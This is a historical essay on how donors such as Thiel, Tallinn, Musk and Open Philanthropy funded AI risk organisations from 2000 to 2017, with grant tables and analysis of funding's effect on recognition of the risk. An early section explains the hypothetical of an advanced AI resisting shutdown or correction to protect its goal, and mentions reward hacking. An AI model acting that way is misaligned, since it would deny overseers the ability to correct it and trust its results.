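# Philanthropic Patronage and the Recognition of AI Risk, 2000 to 2017

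## The funders, the organisations they paid for and the question of which came first

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, above all by pursuing goals its makers did not intend. In 2000 people discussed it mainly on a few internet mailing lists. By 2017 institutes at Oxford and Cambridge studied it, computer scientists could compete for grants to work on it, and the technical literature was growing. Private donors paid for much of that growth, most notably Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Patronage here means private gifts to people or institutions working on a subject, not investment in companies.

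The effect of the gifts is harder to establish. Recognition of AI risk means that some group accepts the danger as deserving serious attention, and the money may have caused that acceptance or followed it. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) trace a community of people worried about AI back to the early 2000s, and partly credit a cryptocurrency billionaire's 2022 gifts with bringing its ideas into the mainstream. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly chapter on these donors, Campos and Schiff find it "difficult to overstate" the importance of Open Philanthropy's money to the field. Both accounts could be true whether the money created the concern or only increased it.

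### The danger itself

The argument for AI risk starts from a machine that outperforms people at most intellectual work, including the design of machines. The statistician I. J. Good pointed out in 1965 that such a machine could design its own successors, so ability might increase very fast. He called it "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Such a machine would pursue the objective its makers wrote down, which may differ from the one they intended. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the example of a system that is built to make paperclips and uses everything within reach to do so because its goal has no limit. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro added in 2008 that a sufficiently advanced system with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself and gather resources, since it cannot make paperclips, for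 example, once it is switched off. If the objective were wrong, the machine could therefore resist people's attempts to correct it, and they might not get another chance. Early writers called the work of preventing this "friendly AI"; researchers now usually call it "value alignment" or just "alignment".

"AI safety" is a wider and looser term than "AI risk". *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) uses the label "Catastrophic Conception" for the habit of defining the field mainly by catastrophic harm from future systems. Other people use "AI safety" to cover accidents, misuse and ordinary unreliability, so a conference or government paper on AI safety may have nothing to do with AI risk.

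### Who founded what, and when

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about superhuman AI since 1996, was twenty when he set up the Singularity Institute (MIRI) with Brian and Sabine Atkins. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, from the public Timelines collection of chronologies, dates the founding to 27 July 2000. The founders wanted smarter-than-human AI to arrive sooner. According to MIRI's own history, Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that aligning such a machine with human values would be a problem, and the institute shifted most of its research to that problem. Campos and Schiff date the shift to 2005. The earlier dating fits the documents better, because Yudkowsky released a draft of *Creating Friendly AI* in April 2001.

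Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal, began giving to the institute in the winter of 2005–06 by matching other people's donations, and remained an important donor until 2015. In January 2013 the institute changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It had sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University, and the sale included an agreement to end the confusion between the two organisations' names (MIRI, 2013).

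Secondary sources are least reliable on the founding date of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Campos and Schiff say Bostrom founded it in 2003. Anders Sandberg, one of its earliest researchers, gives 2005 in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a history by the journalist Ough, ties the founding to a donation that James Martin, an information-technology entrepreneur, made to the university in 2005. The correct year is 2005. The 2003 date may come from confusion with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which opened that year and shared offices with the institute.

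The Oxford school that bore Martin's name supplied 60 per cent of the institute's income up to 2016, though he is not among the four famous donors. The institute's early work dealt largely with the ethics of human enhancement rather than AI. In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risk, meaning threats that could end humanity or ruin its long-term prospects. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014). From about 2011 AI was a main subject of the whole institute, and Open Philanthropy later became its most important funder.

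The philosopher Huw Price, the astrophysicist Martin Rees and Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had co-founded Skype, announced the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in November 2012, before it had premises or long-term funding. In 2013 its acting manager explained in *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study* that a seed gift from Tallinn was now paying to set it up. This is probably why some chronologies, including Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety*, list its launch under 2013. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* does not distinguish the announcement from the later setup, and says only that the centre "was set up with a generous donation".

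Tallinn was also one of five founders of the Future of Life Institute, along with the physicist Max Tegmark of MIT. Timelines' *Timeline of Future of Life Institute* dates the founding to March 2014, while the institute's own *Our history* dates it to May, the month of its launch event. Volunteers ran the institute at first. In January 2015 it brought AI researchers from universities and companies to a conference in Puerto Rico, after which Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, funded its research grants programme. Later that year Musk and Thiel were among the backers of OpenAI, a laboratory that began as a nonprofit.

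Open Philanthropy's start can be dated in several ways. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell, which looks for charities with strong evidence behind them, in 2007. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, started the foundation Good Ventures with Tuna in 2011. That year the two organisations began a joint project, GiveWell Labs. It became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, separated from GiveWell in June 2017 and has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*. It began looking at global catastrophic risks in 2013 and made AI a focus area in 2016. Karnofsky, who had published a long critique of the Singularity Institute in 2012, ran the programme.

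### Recognition by whom

Whether the money created recognition depends on whose recognition is meant. The smallest group is the enthusiasts who met on mailing lists such as Extropians and SL4, many of them transhumanists, people who hope to improve the human body and mind radically through technology. Their concern came before any of the four donors' gifts. The first message on SL4, which covered superintelligent AI and existential risks, dates from February 2000, and according to Ough, Bostrom was writing about machine intelligence as an existential risk by 2001. Thiel's first matching gift came more than four years later. The four donors could have kept the circle going or enlarged it, but they cannot have started it. Individuals had raised the alarm much earlier still. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener warning in 1960 of "the dominance of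 the machine".

AI researchers are a different case, because for years few of them belonged to the circle, so patrons had at least the opportunity to change their minds. Campos and Schiff report others' criticism that only a minority of the staff at the Oxford institute and MIRI had a background in technical AI research. The standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, first mentioned friendly AI in its December 2009 edition, four years after Thiel began giving. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the paper that did most to restate the worry as ordinary research, came out in 2016. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), it set out five practical problems, including reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well on its objective.

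The press and the public listened when famous people spoke. According to *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019), an article that Stephen Hawking, Tegmark, Russell and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek published in April 2014 drew much attention to AI risk. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a bestseller the same year. Hawking's fame did not depend on patrons, but Bostrom wrote his book at an institute funded mostly by Martin. If patronage reached the public through the book, the patron was Martin, whom most accounts leave out.

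Recognition by companies and governments is the hardest to measure. DeepMind's founders, who set out in 2010 to build general AI, had links to the Singularity Institute from the start, and Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel, the company's first investor. For governments, the difficulty is deciding what counts as recognition. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) counts more than thirty national and international AI strategies to which the AI community contributed. But a strategy can discuss privacy and bias at length without mentioning loss of control, so counting them all as recognition of AI risk would give the donors credit or blame for a lot of other people's work.

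### Created, followed, enlarged, or passed along

For each of these groups, the money could be related to the recognition of AI risk in three ways. It created recognition if the group would not have recognised the risk without it. It followed recognition if the group recognised the risk first, attracted the money as a result, and would have gone on much the same without it. It enlarged recognition if the group recognised the risk first and the money then made that recognition wider or faster. A fourth possibility, the relay, is that each funder followed recognition that an earlier funder had helped to pay for. These four possibilities lead to different expectations.

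| Answer | Order of events | Funders' motives | Similar concerns without patrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created | Gifts come before the group shows any interest | Funders hold the concern already and look for people to take it up | Stay obscure, however good the argument |
| Followed | Interest comes first and grows at the same rate after the gifts | Funders respond to a subject that is already respectable | Win acceptance at about the same pace |
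| Enlarged | Interest comes first, and people and publications increase faster after the gifts | Existing advocates persuade funders, who see a shortage of money or staff | Win acceptance, but later or among fewer people |
| Relay | Gifts and new interest alternate | Later funders are persuaded by work or people that earlier gifts supported | Stall once the first volunteers and donors run out |

Whether funders followed concern about AI risk or enlarged it, the concern came first, so evidence about who came first cannot show which they did. The only way to tell is to compare how quickly the concern grew after the gifts with a rough estimate of how quickly it would have grown without them.

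Even if each donor followed earlier work, the donors as a series may have done much more than follow, because one donor's gifts could support the work that drew in the next. One possible chain begins with Thiel, whose matching gifts helped to keep the Singularity Institute going while Yudkowsky wrote the essays that seeded LessWrong, the forum he started in 2009. Tallinn matched donations to the institute in the winter of 2010–11 and corresponded with Karnofsky about it in 2011. He later helped to found the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute, and the Future of Life Institute held its conference just before Musk's gift.

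Each link needs its own proof, however. The earlier gift must have paid for the work, the work must have influenced the later donor, and the work must have been unlikely to appear without that gift. Musk publicly praised *Superintelligence*, but a chain of influence through that book leads back to Martin, not Thiel.

### Why money that came first may not be the cause

If a new group takes an idea seriously two years after a gift to its advocates, the gift may have persuaded the group, or something else may have influenced both donor and group. AI was emerging from a long slump in the early 2010s, which gave rich people and computer scientists the same reason to think about where the technology was going. Effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, may also have influenced both. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great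 Sea of Life*, connect its growth after 2009 with an expansion of "both interest in and support for" the study of existential risk. A movement that recruits both believers and donors will produce gifts and recognition at about the same time, regardless of which influences the other. Donors also choose their subjects, and one who is good at spotting what is about to matter will tend to fund it shortly before others take it up, without having influenced them.

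Gifts may also have helped by giving people time to think. The Singularity Institute began to accept donations on 8 April 2001, ten days before Yudkowsky released the *Creating Friendly AI* draft, but its founders had set out to speed AI up. Martin's gift to Oxford paid for about five years of work, mostly on other subjects, before AI became the main focus. In both cases patrons made a real contribution by supporting people who then changed their minds or followed an argument where it led, but this is very different from paying them to reach a particular conclusion.

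A grant's effect also depends on who else would have paid. Campos and Schiff illustrate this with an invented researcher, Alice, whose grant achieves only the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened if the money had gone to Bob or Alice had found other work. Their real example is Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI. Critics and defenders agreed on its date and amount but disagreed about its effect. Critics held that it sped up the race to build powerful AI. Defenders answered that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere and that the grant bought some influence over safety.

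Whether a funder arrived before or after an organisation proves little about the funder's influence. Rees had published a book on the threats to human survival in 2003, nine years before the Cambridge centre, and the centre's founders announced it before anyone had paid for it. Tallinn's gift then covered lectures, workshops, public outreach and staff time, including time to write applications for larger grants. The centre's first year of work depended on that gift, even though the concern behind the centre already existed.

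## What the financial records show

American charities file a yearly tax return, Form 990, which gives their total donations and spending. The public copy usually omits donors' names. Private foundations file a different version that names the organisations they paid. Some charities also publish lists of donors, and Open Philanthropy keeps a public database of its grants. Of the organisations in this history, the Singularity Institute (MIRI) has financial records covering the longest period. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* links to returns as far back as 2000, and ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, an entry in the news organisation's charity database, gives figures from 2010 onwards. The evidence about the Oxford and Cambridge institutes is thinner because they belonged to British universities, which file no such returns.

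### Who paid for the Singularity Institute

Brian and Sabine Atkins supported the institute from its founding in 2000, but it is unclear how much they gave. They do not appear in MIRI's *Top Contributors*, which names only donors of $5,000 or more who wished to be recognised. In *SIAI—An Examination*, Brandon Reinhart (2011), a possible donor with no tie to the institute, reviewed its returns for 2002 to 2009. He found that from 2002 to 2005 the institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants, and that it stated on its returns that no public funds went into them because he was an officer. The money probably came from people close to the institute, and the Atkinses, its other two founders, are the obvious candidates.

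The sums were small. The institute had about $32,450 at the end of 2004, and the matching funds Thiel offered a year later, $100,000, were about three times that amount. Reinhart found that donations rose from 2006 because of new large donors. In 2007 three people gave a total of $323,000 (Thiel $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000). Zahra is not on MIRI's list either, though he gave almost as much as Thiel.

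Thiel may have offered more than he paid. *Thiel Foundation*, a profile on the longevity website Live Forever Club, credits him with half of a $400,000 matching fund in May 2007, or $200,000. Perhaps other donors gave too little to trigger the full match, or Thiel paid part of it in another year. The $125,000 figure is safer because it comes from tax filings.

There is enough evidence for 2010 to estimate that Thiel gave about a third of the institute's donations that year. According to Karnofsky's (2011) notes of a conversation in February 2011, the institute's staff estimated that it had brought in $500,000 to $700,000 over the past year, $250,000 of it from Thiel. That would make his share between 36 and 50 per cent. The totals in the 2010 tax return are larger: $756,002 in donations and $914,898 in income of all kinds, including $158,891 that came chiefly from the Singularity Summit.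 Thiel's $250,000 is 33 per cent of the donations, or 27 per cent of the income. The tax return is the better basis for the estimate because the staff had called their figures rough, and the chief operating officer, Amy Willey, told Karnofsky by email that receipts for 2010 would exceed the $631,794 of 2009. However, the "past year" the staff had in mind may not have been the calendar year.

MIRI lists $1,627,000 from the Thiel Foundation in all. Even if all of it had arrived between 2010 and 2014, it would have been about a third of the $4.99 million that the institute received in donations in those years. Unless Thiel also gave large sums that are not on the list, other people supplied most of the money from 2010 on. The institute probably depended on Thiel more heavily in the years just before. In *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), an earlier draft of the same study, Reinhart judged that the institute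 could not have provided the services it did without Thiel's initial support.

AI was a minor part of Thiel's philanthropy. The Thiel Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* (2015) puts its charitable distributions, including running costs, at $43.3 million from 2009 to 2014. The institute's listed total is less than 4 per cent of that, even though it includes gifts from other years. According to Inside Philanthropy's *Thiel Foundation*, the foundation gave $3.5 million for anti-ageing research, more than twice the institute's total.

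In 2010–11, Tallinn and Edwin Evans, an entrepreneur who later chaired MIRI's board, jointly offered to match donations up to $125,000. MIRI now credits Tallinn with $1,631,447, slightly more than Thiel, but that total covers gifts up to April 2026. Timelines records that Tallinn made two gifts in 2020, worth $823,000 together, on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a later grantmaking scheme. If MIRI counts them under Tallinn's name and not the Fund's, at most $808,000 remains for all other years. His seed gift to the Cambridge centre cannot be added because the university's account gives no figure.

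### Musk and Open Philanthropy

Musk's $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute, announced in January 2015, was more than ten times what MIRI had spent in all of 2014. It was also the first of the famous donors' gifts that ordinary AI researchers could apply for, through the institute's grants competition.

Open Philanthropy joined the same programme in 2015 with a grant of $1,186,000, listed in its grants database as "Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction". By the end of 2017 it had also given the institute two grants of $100,000 each for general support. It gave MIRI $500,000 in August 2016 and, that December, $32,000 to AI Impacts, a small project that studies how AI might develop.

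The sums rose sharply in 2017. Open Philanthropy committed $30 million over three years to OpenAI and, in October, $3.75 million over three years to MIRI, after a favourable outside review of one of MIRI's papers. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) states that its staff now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. All these grants total $35.7 million, with 84 per cent going to OpenAI. The true total is higher, because Open Philanthropy also funded university work, including a new Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

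### What the whole field spent

Grants record money promised, while separate estimates cover what organisations actually spent. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written in 2015, put the annual budgets of MIRI and the Oxford institute at about $1 million each. Sebastian Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) added up the budgets of organisations explicitly trying to reduce the danger from superintelligent machines. The total for 2014 was $1.75 million, almost all of it spent by the same two institutes.

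The two sources agree well. In its 2014 return, MIRI reported spending $947,787, which leaves about $800,000 for Oxford. Farquhar counted only each organisation's work on AI. Farquhar's figure for MIRI's 2016 budget, $1.75 million, is within $15,000 of the figure in the return.

| Year | Farquhar's estimate for the field | MIRI's spending (tax returns) | MIRI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | $0.95 million | 54% |
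| 2015 | $3.28 million | $1.65 million | 50% |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | $1.76 million | 27% |
| 2017 | $10.5 million (forecast) | $2.12 million | 20% |

Musk's money accounted for little of the first doubling, from 2014 to 2015. Farquhar attributed most of it to growth at MIRI and to the first safety researchers at companies. He assumed that the Future of Life Institute's grantees spent nothing in 2015, 37 per cent of their money in 2016, 31 per cent in 2017 and the rest later. This assumption reflects how long universities take to process a grant, and individual projects may have moved faster. If it is roughly right, the competition contributed to the second doubling, in 2016. Farquhar counted more than fifty organisations with programmes on the subject that year.

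Farquhar's figures for companies are much less reliable. They are based on conversations about how much time individual researchers spent on safety, and they assume a cost of $300,000 per person. At that rate, the three or four safety researchers at Google DeepMind at the end of 2016 would cost about as much in a year as all of MIRI did in 2014. Some of them had moved there from MIRI and the Oxford institute, so spending rose more than the amount of work did. Farquhar also left out computer scientists whose work on verification or control might prove useful but who did not think of it as AI safety.

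Farquhar made the 2017 forecast before Open Philanthropy announced its OpenAI grant. One year's instalment of the grant, $10 million, would have nearly equalled the forecast for the entire field. But most of OpenAI's staff were building AI, and Farquhar thought it had only about one full-time researcher's worth of safety work at the end of 2016, so counting the whole grant as money for AI risk would greatly overstate the field's funding.

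### Donors whom most accounts leave out

The Oxford Martin School supplied 60 per cent of the Oxford institute's income up to 2016 and may have given more than Thiel and Tallinn together. If the institute's income averaged $500,000 a year, half its 2015 budget, over its first eleven years, the school's share would be about $3.3 million. That is twice Thiel's listed total, though much of the school's money paid for work on subjects other than AI.

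In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, announced £10 million over ten years for a Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. That was about $15 million at the time, one and a half times Musk's gift, but AI risk was only one part of the centre's broader subject, AI and society. Public research councils also contributed. The European Research Council backed a project of Bostrom's at Oxford from the mid-2010s, and Farquhar warned that academic grants then supporting the Oxford institute would run out in 2018.

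MIRI counts 4,813 contributors over its history. Soares (2015), then its executive director, reported that its summer fundraiser that year raised $631,957 from 263 donors, more than any previous fundraiser. That was 40 per cent of the year's donations. The average gift was about $2,400, though a few very large gifts may have raised that figure. Some lesser-known donors gave nearly as much as the famous ones. MIRI lists lifetime totals of $750,000 from the programmer Loren Merritt and $639,196 from Evans.

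The institute also earned money from people who attended the Singularity Summit. In 2011 its programmes, chiefly the conference, brought in $282,134, or 30 per cent of its income. Staff told Karnofsky that the conference made only a slight profit, so this income paid for little else. Thiel's share of the institute's funding is smaller when this income is counted than when only donations are.

Cryptocurrency made several new donors rich enough to give large sums. In January 2014 Jed McCaleb, the creator of the payment system Ripple, gave MIRI $500,000 worth of its currency, XRP. In December 2017 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave $763,970 worth of Ethereum's currency to a MIRI fundraiser that raised $2.5 million from more than 300 donors. An anonymous Ethereum investor, whom MIRI lists among its donors of at least $500,000, also gave in 2017. The dollar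 value of such gifts changes with the price of the currency. MIRI's 2014 return lists a loss of $129,329 on the sale of assets, which may mean that McCaleb's XRP fell in price before MIRI sold it.

### Before and after 2015

The main dated gifts, in the amounts that donors or recipients announced, are these:

| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Brian and Sabine Atkins | Singularity Institute | Unknown |
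| 2005–06 | Thiel | Singularity Institute | $100,000 (match) |
| 2007 | Thiel | Singularity Institute | $125,000 |
| 2007 | Robert Zahra | Singularity Institute | $123,000 |
| 2007 | Brian Cartmell | Singularity Institute | $75,000 |
| About 2010 | Thiel | Singularity Institute | $250,000 (staff estimate) |
| 2010–11 | Tallinn and Edwin Evans | Singularity Institute | Up to $125,000 (match) |
| 2012–13 | Tallinn | Cambridge centre | Unknown |
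| 2014 | Jed McCaleb | MIRI | $500,000 in XRP |
| 2015 | Musk | Future of Life Institute | $10 million |
| 2015 | Open Philanthropy | Future of Life Institute | $1,186,000 |
| 2015 | 263 donors | MIRI | $631,957 |
| 2015 | Leverhulme Trust | Centre for the Future of Intelligence | £10 million over ten years |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $500,000 |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | AI Impacts | $32,000 |
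| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million over three years |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years |
| 2017 | Vitalik Buterin | MIRI | $763,970 in Ethereum |
| 2017 | Anonymous Ethereum investor | MIRI | At least $500,000 |

Documented giving by the four best-known donors before 2015 totals at most $2.4 million. This consists of all of Thiel's listed giving to MIRI and whatever part of Tallinn's does not date from 2020. Between 2015 and 2017, Musk and Open Philanthropy committed $45.7 million, nearly nineteen times as much. Without the OpenAI grant, they committed $15.7 million, still more than six times as much. Donations to MIRI grew far less, from $4.99 million over the five years to 2014 to $9.71 million over the next three.

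About 95 per cent of the documented money from the four donors came after *Superintelligence* appeared, so it cannot have caused the attention the book drew in 2014. If these donors created recognition of AI risk in any group before then, they did it with a couple of million dollars spread over nine years and Tallinn's unrecorded gifts.

Commitments were also much larger than payments. If OpenAI and MIRI received their grants in equal yearly instalments, and the Future of Life Institute's grantees spent Musk's money on Farquhar's schedule, only about $20 million of the $45.7 million would have been available for work before the end of 2017. MIRI's accounts show the same lag on a small scale. Its December fundraiser and the full Open Philanthropy grant add up to $6.25 million, more than the $5.85 million in donations on its 2017 return, so it cannot have counted the whole grant that year.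 It spent $2.12 million in 2017 and ended the year with net assets of $7.6 million, so most of what donors gave it that year paid for later work.

### Totals that mislead

As evidence about the years to 2017, MIRI's list is most misleading about Open Philanthropy. It credits Open Philanthropy with $15.9 million, but the funder's grants to MIRI up to the end of 2017 came to $4.25 million. Most of the rest came in 2019, when Open Philanthropy (2019) recommended $2.65 million, and in 2020, when it added $7.7 million. MIRI also counts matching funds that a gift attracted as part of the giver's total. This may be one reason its figure is higher than the $14.7 million given for the period to July 2022 in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site.

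Money that passes through several organisations is easy to count twice. Musk and Open Philanthropy both gave to the Future of Life Institute, which helped pay for a research centre on AI strategy at Oxford. The same dollars could appear as Musk's gift, as the Future of Life Institute's grant and as Oxford's income. Farquhar tried to count this money only once, under Oxford, but admitted that some double counting might remain. MIRI lists $412,252 from the Future of Life Institute, and some of that was probably Musk's money too.

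Thiel, Tallinn and Musk also invested in DeepMind, which was trying to build general AI, and Google paid them for their shares when it bought the company in 2014. The investments may have let the three men influence what DeepMind's founders thought about safety. But the money paid for AI development and came back to the investors, so adding it to their gifts would overstate what they spent on AI risk.

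Press tallies err in the opposite direction, by leaving patrons out. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donors Pour $583 Million Into Artificial-Intelligence Programs and Research* (2018) counted publicly announced gifts from nine wealthy donors since 2015. Those made by the end of 2017 came to $76 million, of which Musk's gift was 13 per cent. Two American colleges received $54 million of the total to teach AI, computing and cybersecurity. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, gave another $10 million to a fund for the ethics and governance of AI, a much wider subject than AI risk. The tally omits Open Philanthropy, although its OpenAI grant would have been the second-largest gift of those three years.

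## How Thiel, Tallinn and Musk came to give

Financial records give the dates and sizes of the gifts but not the reasons for them. Evidence of the reasons comes from what donors and recipients have said about what the donor believed beforehand, who persuaded him and what he thought the money would buy. Most of them gave these accounts years later. Mailing-list archives, newsletters and interviews preserve some of what they said at the time, which sometimes contradicts the later accounts.

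### The Atkinses and Yudkowsky's change of mind

Before the Singularity Institute existed, Yudkowsky wanted superhuman AI to arrive soon and saw no danger in it. In March 1999 he launched a mailing list for people working towards the Singularity, the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence begins to transform the world. According to the list's charter, *LIST: Singularitarians*, its members hoped to reach it "as fast as possible". In January 2000 he published *The Plan to Singularity*, a sketch of the whole route, and wrote that he intended to spend his life making it real. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), one of a series of posts about his early mistakes, he recalled wanting any superintelligence at all, built by whatever method looked workable. He had assumed that it would understand what was right better than people did, and would act on it. Brian Atkins,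 an internet entrepreneur, and his co-founder Sabine Atkins began to support the institute while Yudkowsky still held this view.

Yudkowsky's first doubt came later in 2000, according to another post in the series, *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008). It occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them, even if nothing was really right or wrong. His theory let him dismiss this, because if nothing was right, nobody was obliged to respect people's preferences. But people who held that preference would have a reason to oppose his project, and he disliked leaving even a small hole in his argument. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute and would presumably rather not die. Yudkowsky did not want to "taint the ethics of our cooperation", so he began to work out how a programmer might give an AI a fallback morality.

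Atkins gave Yudkowsky a reason not to drop the doubt and paid for the time he spent on it, but the doubt did not come from Atkins. Yudkowsky thinks his reasons for starting on the details hardly mattered, as long as he started.

Messages from the time support this account. On 24 September 2000, two months after the institute's founding, Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, complained to the Extropians mailing list that he had been making his case "for weeks" without effect, so the doubt came no later than early September. In another message to the list that October, he mentioned a "Friendly AI" section of his design document that he had not yet published.

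Atkins had taken up the concern by then too. On 2 October, in *Re: Pointless Re: Eugene's nuclear threat*, he told a critic that the institute should be the least of his worries, since it had no plans to use evolutionary programming, a method Yudkowsky had earlier been willing to try. Three weeks later, in *Re: JOIN THE EXI! FUND THE REVOLUTION!*, Atkins wrote of "the all important friendly AI issue" and assured readers that when Yudkowsky spoke of the Singularity he meant a friendly one. Atkins was defending an organisation he funded, so he had reason to make it sound careful. But the exchange shows that people outside the institute were already questioning it about danger.

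The institute's tax returns do not show that its founders were concerned about AI risk in July 2000. Timelines lists the purpose on the returns for 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". But the institute could not have completed its 2000 return until the year was over, and by then Yudkowsky had changed his mind.

The later date of 2005, which Campos and Schiff give for the institute's shift, is harder to explain, but it may reflect how gradual the change was. In 2001 Yudkowsky still regarded friendliness as a precaution and still wanted to start building AI. That April he told the journalist Declan McCullagh, in an email that Eugene Leitl (2001) forwarded to the Extropians, that the institute had no code, was begging for money to write some, and was meanwhile doing what it could to make the Singularity safer. The institute's announcement in *Singularity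 Institute receives tax-exempt status*, which the Foresight Institute published, listed Friendly AI alongside self-improving AI among its subjects of analysis. In June the Singularity Institute released the finished version of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), its first long treatment of the problem, and in July it began work on Flare, a programming language meant to help create a superhuman AI.

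Yudkowsky dates his full conversion to about 2002 or soon after. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he traces it to a plot device in a science-fiction story he was trying to write, a physical effect that forced the future into a narrow range of outcomes without any mind behind it. He came to see intelligence as a similar process, one that would steer the future toward its goals whether or not they were good. He admitted to himself only then that the AI he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity. Donors supported him during this time but had no part in his change of mind.

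The Singularity Institute cancelled Flare in 2003. By May 2004 it was telling supporters in its newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), that the theory of Friendly AI "must be sufficiently complete before the project can responsibly begin". So even the most cautious version of its position was public before 2005. The institute moved in 2005 and, by the end of that year, Thiel had become its most important donor. Dating its concern to 2005 would wrongly suggest that the concern began with his money.

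### What Thiel thought he was paying for

In February 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, much closer to technology investors. Thiel met Yudkowsky at a dinner that year and joined the institute's board of advisers in February 2006, during his first offer to match donations.

The best evidence of Thiel's motives is an interview from the Singularity Summit of September 2007, which Reason published as *Technology Is at the Center*. Thiel said he gave to worthwhile causes that no market would support, especially those that might take 20 to 40 years to pay off. In his view, companies could not wait that long, and governments and universities often found such work too unconventional. He considered the institute a great example of such a cause, and thought research on extending human life was similarly underfunded.

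AI risk played a small part in this reasoning. The interviewer brought up Bill Joy, a computer scientist who wanted people to give up work on AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology because it was too dangerous. Thiel agreed that the technologies had dangers, but thought that if virtuous people abandoned them, evil people would develop them instead. His examples were the Chinese military and groups working for terrorists. He preferred to "hit the accelerator really hard". Thiel therefore mainly feared that evil people would build the technology, while the institute feared that even well-meaning builders would get it wrong. He also thought the Singularity might come through biology instead of computers, and he would not put a probability on it.

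Still, he told the same interviewer that he wanted to make sure technology took a good path and not a bad one. He appeared on a panel with Yudkowsky at the 2009 summit, where a blogger for The New Atlantis reported him saying that once he found out about the Singularity, it was natural to get on board and "save the world", which could mean saving it from AI or with AI.

In January 2023 Thiel described his history with the institute to the Oxford Union, a student debating society, in remarks transcribed in the blog post *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023). He remembered the institute as pushing an "accelerationist" and utopian view of technology, with some care about risks. When he got back in touch with people from it around 2015, they no longer seemed to be pushing AI as fast. He thought the group had turned into something like an "escapist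 Burning Man camp" and had moved from transhumanism to wanting to slow technology down.

Thiel has also said he thought the group was building advanced AI. The institute stated on its tax returns that it existed to create an AI, and from 2007 that it would "develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence". That year it made Ben Goertzel, an AI developer, its director of research, and in 2008 it gave a grant to help start OpenCog, his open-source project to build general AI. It later lost interest in OpenCog, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010. A donor who gave between 2005 and 2009 could reasonably believe he was supporting people who meant to build AI, even though they had produced little.

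Thiel almost certainly knew that the institute considered smarter-than-human AI dangerous. A year before his first gift, the institute told supporters that it could not responsibly start building AI until it had a theory of how to make it friendly. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a 2004 paper, Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that learns to make humans smile and ends up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He added that wiping out humanity was an easier problem than making an AI friendly. Reason's introduction to the 2007 interview described the institute's chief goal as making sure that smarter-than-human machines would be friendly. At Oxford, Thiel recalled that people in those years had thought such a machine "kind of dangerous" and expected to have to work hard to align it with humans.

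Thiel and Yudkowsky at first agreed about how to respond to the danger. In 2001 Yudkowsky still made the standard arguments against banning technologies, much as Thiel did in 2007. By 2008 Yudkowsky had more sympathy with people who worried about technology's downsides, and in April 2013 MIRI announced that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of friendly AI. Thiel's impression that the institute had stopped pushing AI therefore has some basis. He noticed the change in 2015, the same year he stopped being an important donor.

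The break became public and theological in September 2025, when Thiel gave a series of private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist. According to AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025), which relies on recordings that the Washington Post reviewed, he said that the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer". Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is 'Someone Like' This AI Doomer* quotes the passage more fully. In earlier centuries, he said, the Antichrist would have been an evil scientist. By then Eliezer Yudkowsky was calling for an international treaty to stop the race to superintelligence.

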